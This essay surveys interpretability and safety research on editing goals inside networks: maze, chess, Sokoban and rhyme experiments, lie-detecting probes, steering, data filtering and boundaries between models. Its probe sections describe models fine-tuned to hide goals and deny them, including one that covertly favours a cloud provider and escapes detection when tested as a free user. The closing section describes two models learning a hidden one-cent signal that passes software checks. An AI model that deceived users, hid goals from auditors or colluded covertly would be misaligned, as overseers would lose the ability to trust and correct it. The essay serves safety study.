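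Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, because people already take on almost any task. One acquaintance's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth also thinks that most people act from habit most of the time, and that someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human. The example is better evidence that people have a slot for tasks than that they have a slot for goals, because a person who accepts a job has their own reasons for doing so and can quit when those reasons change.

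Another commenter objected that retargeted systems would be less capable. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search with specialized rules for judging whether a move helps to win. To make it keep as many pawns as possible instead, someone could reuse the search but would need new rules and new endgame tables. A retargeted AI could therefore lose out to AIs trained for their goals from the start. The replies were that any AI general enough to be a major danger must cope well with unfamiliar tasks, and that pursuing a good goal inefficiently might be enough if developers could retarget all the AIs that matter.

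### A maze network with two goals

The experiment closest to Wentworth's proposal used a maze-navigating network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4% accurate. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it acts on.

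About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, but also some other information.

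Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the cheese away, targeted each square in turn, and computed

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps on the direct path and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at each step. In 13-by-13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are typical probabilities per step, so they make the edits look more reliable than they are. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without one wrong move is below 3%, although a network that strays can still turn back.

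Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels. The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner, but even far from that route, they made the network more likely to reach the target.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". "Retargetable" is true only in a limited sense, because the edited network still seeks cheese and only its information about where the cheese is has changed. Replacing the goal would mean making the network seek something different, such as the bottom-left corner, in every new maze. The experimenters instead had to pick a square in each maze and apply the edit every time the network chose a move.

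### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program written by people. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which evaluates each position once and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't, and looked for signs of the third move in the winning line, which is the player's move after the opponent replies.

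The network processes each square of the board as a separate token. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity at the square where the third move would land with its activity at the same square on a slightly altered board. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the replacement with the largest effect lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

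This is good evidence that the network represents moves it hasn't made yet and uses them to choose its current move. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would, and they didn't try to give it another goal.

Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of its chances favored the position after the winning move. Steering the network away from safe play recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles, so a learned bias toward safe play seems to be a major cause.

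This is a problem for retargeting. Even if an engineer found the look-ahead and gave it a new goal, later layers could still override its plans with heuristics the network learned under the old goal.

Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous anyway. Leela's network is some evidence against this, because it plays very strong chess with a mixture of look-ahead and learned heuristics. But chess is a narrow domain, and his suggestion is about systems with much more general abilities.

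### Rewriting plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. They trained classifiers on the network's activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step there and whether it would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move, as expected if it were still planning.

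Bush and colleagues then tried to write plans into the network. In levels built for this test, the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the classifier's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct first step to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar strength.

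| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results with random directions varied a lot, but the real edits did much better on average. The real edits specified only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. Other parts of the network use the new content, so the plan can be replaced. The goal stayed the same throughout, because the agent was still pushing every box onto a target.

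*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar agent makes its plans. Of the agent's 96 channels, 59 hold planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them from both ends. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

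Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the agent they studied is one, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. If they are right, the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues worried about exists, at least in miniature. But their account also shows that part of the agent's goal isn't stored as a replaceable component. Training penalized the agent 0.1 points per step, so it learned to prefer short paths, yet its path channels don't record path length. Short paths win because the network extends every path at about the same speed, and a short one connects first. An engineer who wanted the agent to prefer long paths would find no stored preference to reverse and would have to change how paths grow or compete. Moving a target might be easier, since some channels record where the targets are, but that would resemble moving the cheese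 in a maze, which leaves the goal itself unchanged.

The maze, chess and Sokoban networks were each trained on a single goal, so training put little pressure on them to develop a component that could hold other goals. Shah expected such systems to have built-in shortcuts. The experiments are therefore a weak test of Wentworth's prediction about systems that must handle many goals.

### Planning a rhyme

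Language models handle many goals, since each prompt can set a new task. Researchers have looked for planning in them by asking for rhymes, because rhyming is easier when the writer chooses a line's last word in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet and examined their activity at the line break, before the second line began. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a classifier could predict the coming rhyme from that activity.

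They then swapped in activity from a prompt with a different rhyme. This had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where at the best layer the second line took the other prompt's rhyme 63% of the time. Changing only what five attention heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. In the other models, swapping activity at the line break did almost nothing, because they kept using the last word of the first line. A classifier can therefore detect a plan at a position where the model doesn't use it.

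The other models may still plan, but from a different place. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering a model's rhyme features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The change was larger than random sampling produces in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it covered, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

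Gemma's planned rhyme comes closer to a goal stored in one replaceable place than anything in the game-playing networks. A few attention heads write it to a known location, and the rest of the model uses whatever is there. But the rhyme is a target for one line of verse, and it comes from the prompt. Replacing it leaves intact whatever makes the model try to rhyme when asked. Users already change a model's short-term targets by typing a new request. A safety plan needs to change how the model treats requests, such as whether it carries them out faithfully or only when doing so serves some other end, and finding the rhyme doesn't help an engineer find what determines this.

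To test whether a lasting goal can be replaced, researchers could train an agent on many goals, change its weights once, and put it in new situations where the old and new goals call for opposite actions. They would also have to train it further to see whether the new goal lasts. If the old goal still earns more reward, gradient descent may rebuild it. Wentworth's idea of retargeting the search during training has this problem too, unless the developers also change the reward.

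### If heuristics carry the goal

When a network's goal is spread over many heuristics, an edit may redirect only part of its behavior. Suppose a company has trained a shopping assistant to maximize sales, and an engineer finds the part that compares plans and edits it to favor the customer's interests. When a customer asks an unusual question, the assistant compares several answers and recommends the cheaper product. But in the most common conversations, such as those at checkout, it still offers an extended warranty and mentions that stock is running low, because heuristics produce these responses without using the part that the engineer edited.

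That may still be worth having. The company could train away each leftover habit as it found it, and meanwhile customers would get better answers to their harder questions. But this falls well short of eliminating the inner alignment problem, because someone has to find every situation in which the old habits still operate. An engineer who tests the assistant only on difficult questions, where it is most likely to compare plans, would miss most of those situations.

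The edited system could also be harder to predict than the original. An assistant that always pushes sales is consistent, while one with a new goal and old habits switches between them depending on the situation, as the maze network switches between going to the cheese and going to the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict which one the network would go to fairly well, but they knew what both goals were and could run the network in thousands of mazes.

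## Plans that need less separation

Some safety plans can work even if a network isn't modular, unlike plans to delete knowledge, remove deception or replace a goal. They can do this because they only read the network's activity, push that activity in some direction, control what the network learns, or put boundaries between whole models. Each still relies on an assumption that is weaker than modularity but could be false.

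### Reading activity with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model, such as whether it is lying, from its internal activity:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer and token, $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$ using labeled examples. The information has to be readable, but it can be spread across many neurons. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is 0.1 higher on average when a model lies, and varies independently by about 1 for other reasons. Any one neuron is a poor indicator of lying. But the sum of all 1,000 is 100 higher on average during lies and varies by only about 32, so a cutoff halfway between the two averages would be right about 94% of the time.

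In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found something like this in real models by repeatedly looking for a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removing it, and searching again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Having so many directions would make deception harder to remove, but a probe needs only one of them to detect it.

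The probe still works only if lies look the same in real use as in its training examples. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this with models they had fine-tuned to hide something. One model treats every user as a woman, such as by using feminine endings in French translations, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers count the denial as a lie because the model states its belief about the user's gender in its written reasoning.

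They tried two probes. An older design is trained on true and false statements, while a new one reads the model's activity at the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked whether it just lied. The table compares lies the model was prompted to tell with lies it was fine-tuned to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. Here, AUROC (the AUC of the LACUNA tests) is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer.

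| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A probe that flags 1% of honest answers would score 0.52 if it caught 5% of lies. The AUROC of 0.75 means some signal remains, so part of the problem is the cutoff, which the researchers set using ordinary answers. Cutoffs also affected an earlier headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the older probe caught 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but it caught 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected how the cutoff was set.

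These tests leave many questions unanswered. Nobody trained the models to evade the probes, and all of the models learned to lie by imitating written examples. Lying that a model learned by itself during training might look different internally. The researchers also had to confirm each lie in some other way before using it, so the tests excluded the lies that are hardest to detect.

Bigger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 163,016 conversations and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the other three. However, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two replies is much simpler and did about as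 well. So these tests are weak evidence that reading a model's internal activity adds anything to asking it.

The eighth model steers business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When free users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. A probe detects only what is active, so an auditor who tested the model as a free user would have found almost nothing.

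A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 57% of those and flagged 2% of the honest ones would raise about 2,055 alarms in 100,000 conversations, of which 57 would be correct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that one common type of probe often flags fiction and role-play, so it may be detecting invention instead of deceit.

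### Steering

Steering changes a model's activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The direction $v$ is usually the average activity on prompts that express a behavior minus the average on prompts that suppress it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The behavior doesn't need its own part of the network, but adding $v$ has to have a consistent effect. Overlapping features make side effects likely. If three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, adding 1 along one of them lowers the other two by 0.5 each.

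*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors affected 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On average, steering one behavior had side effects on 33% to 50% of the measured behaviors, or about 22 to 33 of them. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 points for steering in a random direction. Much of this came from one pattern, in which steering made the model wordier or terser.

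Overlap between directions doesn't explain most of these effects. If it did, steering A would change B with the same sign as steering B changes A. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs with effects both ways, the effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues could still predict the sign of 68% to 78% of the major side effects without steering the model, which would help a developer decide what to test.

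Steering can also act on a model's whole character. Earlier work on "persona vectors" found directions for individual traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 characters, such as a hermit or a consultant. They obtained an axis by subtracting the average activity for these characters from the activity for the model's ordinary assistant character. Models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when helping with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness.

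Lu and colleagues then corrected the activity only when it drifted too far:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula moves activity at 3 up to 5 and leaves activity at 7 unchanged.

In two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this prevented nearly 60% of the harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful character. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a better tradeoff than most edits to the weights achieve, though Lu and colleagues picked the layers and the limit that did best on these same tests. The prompts had originally worked at least 65% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work. The axis also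 measures how far a character is from the assistant, rather than how harmful it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

A method that corrects a model only when necessary has to recognize when correction is needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one such method lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 16 points when steering toward honesty, because it treated neutral text as dishonest. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the original.

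The effect of a direction can also change with context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait differently depending on the character they are playing. Probes and steering may therefore work less well as a model leaves its ordinary character, which is when a developer would most want them to work. Steering also lasts only while somebody applies it, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

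### Filtering the training data

Developers who leave dangerous text out of the training data don't need to know where the network would have stored it, or whether those weights could be separated from the rest. They do need to be able to separate the dangerous text from the other training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then decided which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

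The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge showed no clear loss. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, they resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a protection that scrambles a trained model's activity on hazardous text. We would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

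Later work on smaller models supports this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing whole documents had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens was like cutting it by a factor of 7,000. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model to do badly on medical text while it learned everything else. The model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have after filtering alone. But this method changes weights that the model may use for other subjects, and stronger suppression trades off against performance on the material to be kept.

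The large gap between filtering documents and filtering tokens shows how mixed the data is. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from English pages, some of which quoted a little French. A filter that works on whole pages has to either keep the French or throw away the English around it. Filtering by token avoids much of this problem, though it still slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology.

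Some material can't be separated even at that scale. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. A sentence explaining why a virus spreads through the air could help someone design a ventilation system or a weapon. The developer then faces the same trade-off as with a tangled network.

Mislabeled text causes a similar problem. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything. The approach relies on a large enough model being able to learn the harmless material from the remaining text. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

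Even perfect filtering of training data only keeps knowledge out of a model. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it never learned. Filtering also seems less useful against tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

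Traits may even pass through data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. A filter that looks for mentions of cats would miss such data. But the paper attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, so it may not be a problem in ordinary training.

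### Boundaries between models

Developers can also accept that each network is tangled and rely on separation between networks instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence comes from many systems that each provide a service, such as developing new AI. He offered this as an alternative to the usual picture of very advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies this framework to large language models.

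Suppose a company uses one model to read invoices and another to make payments. The invoice model may send the payment model only a supplier from a list of 1,000 and an amount up to $10,000, specified to the cent. Ordinary software can reject anything else, so nobody has to study the weights to find the boundary between the models. This message format allows about a billion different messages, or 30 bits. A free-text message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 1,560 bits, enough to pass on a false story or instructions hidden in an invoice. The company can also replace the payment model without retraining the invoice model, as long as the new one accepts the same format.

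This limits communication between the models, but not necessarily their abilities. Drexler's proposal predates today's general-purpose models, and a company would now probably build both services from the same model. The invoice reader would then have as much knowledge of chemistry or persuasion as any other copy. To limit its abilities too, the company would have to train a narrower model, for example by filtering its training data.

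The usual objection is that such boundaries reduce performance too much to last. The invoice reader might detect a likely duplicate bill but have no field in which to report it. Some work is also hard to divide. For example, writing an essay about a complicated idea requires keeping the whole idea in mind. If a developer trains the parts together, end to end, the training determines what they pass on, and this often works better than an arrangement designed by people. Competition would then favor companies that replace the form with free text or merge the two models into one.

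Training the models together can weaken the boundary even if the form stays. If the company rewards both models for correct payments, the reader might learn to change the amount by one cent to mean "probably a duplicate", and the payment model might learn to respond to that signal. Every form would still pass the software's checks. To rely on the boundary, the company would have to train the two models separately, and keep doing so even if its competitors got better results by training theirs together.
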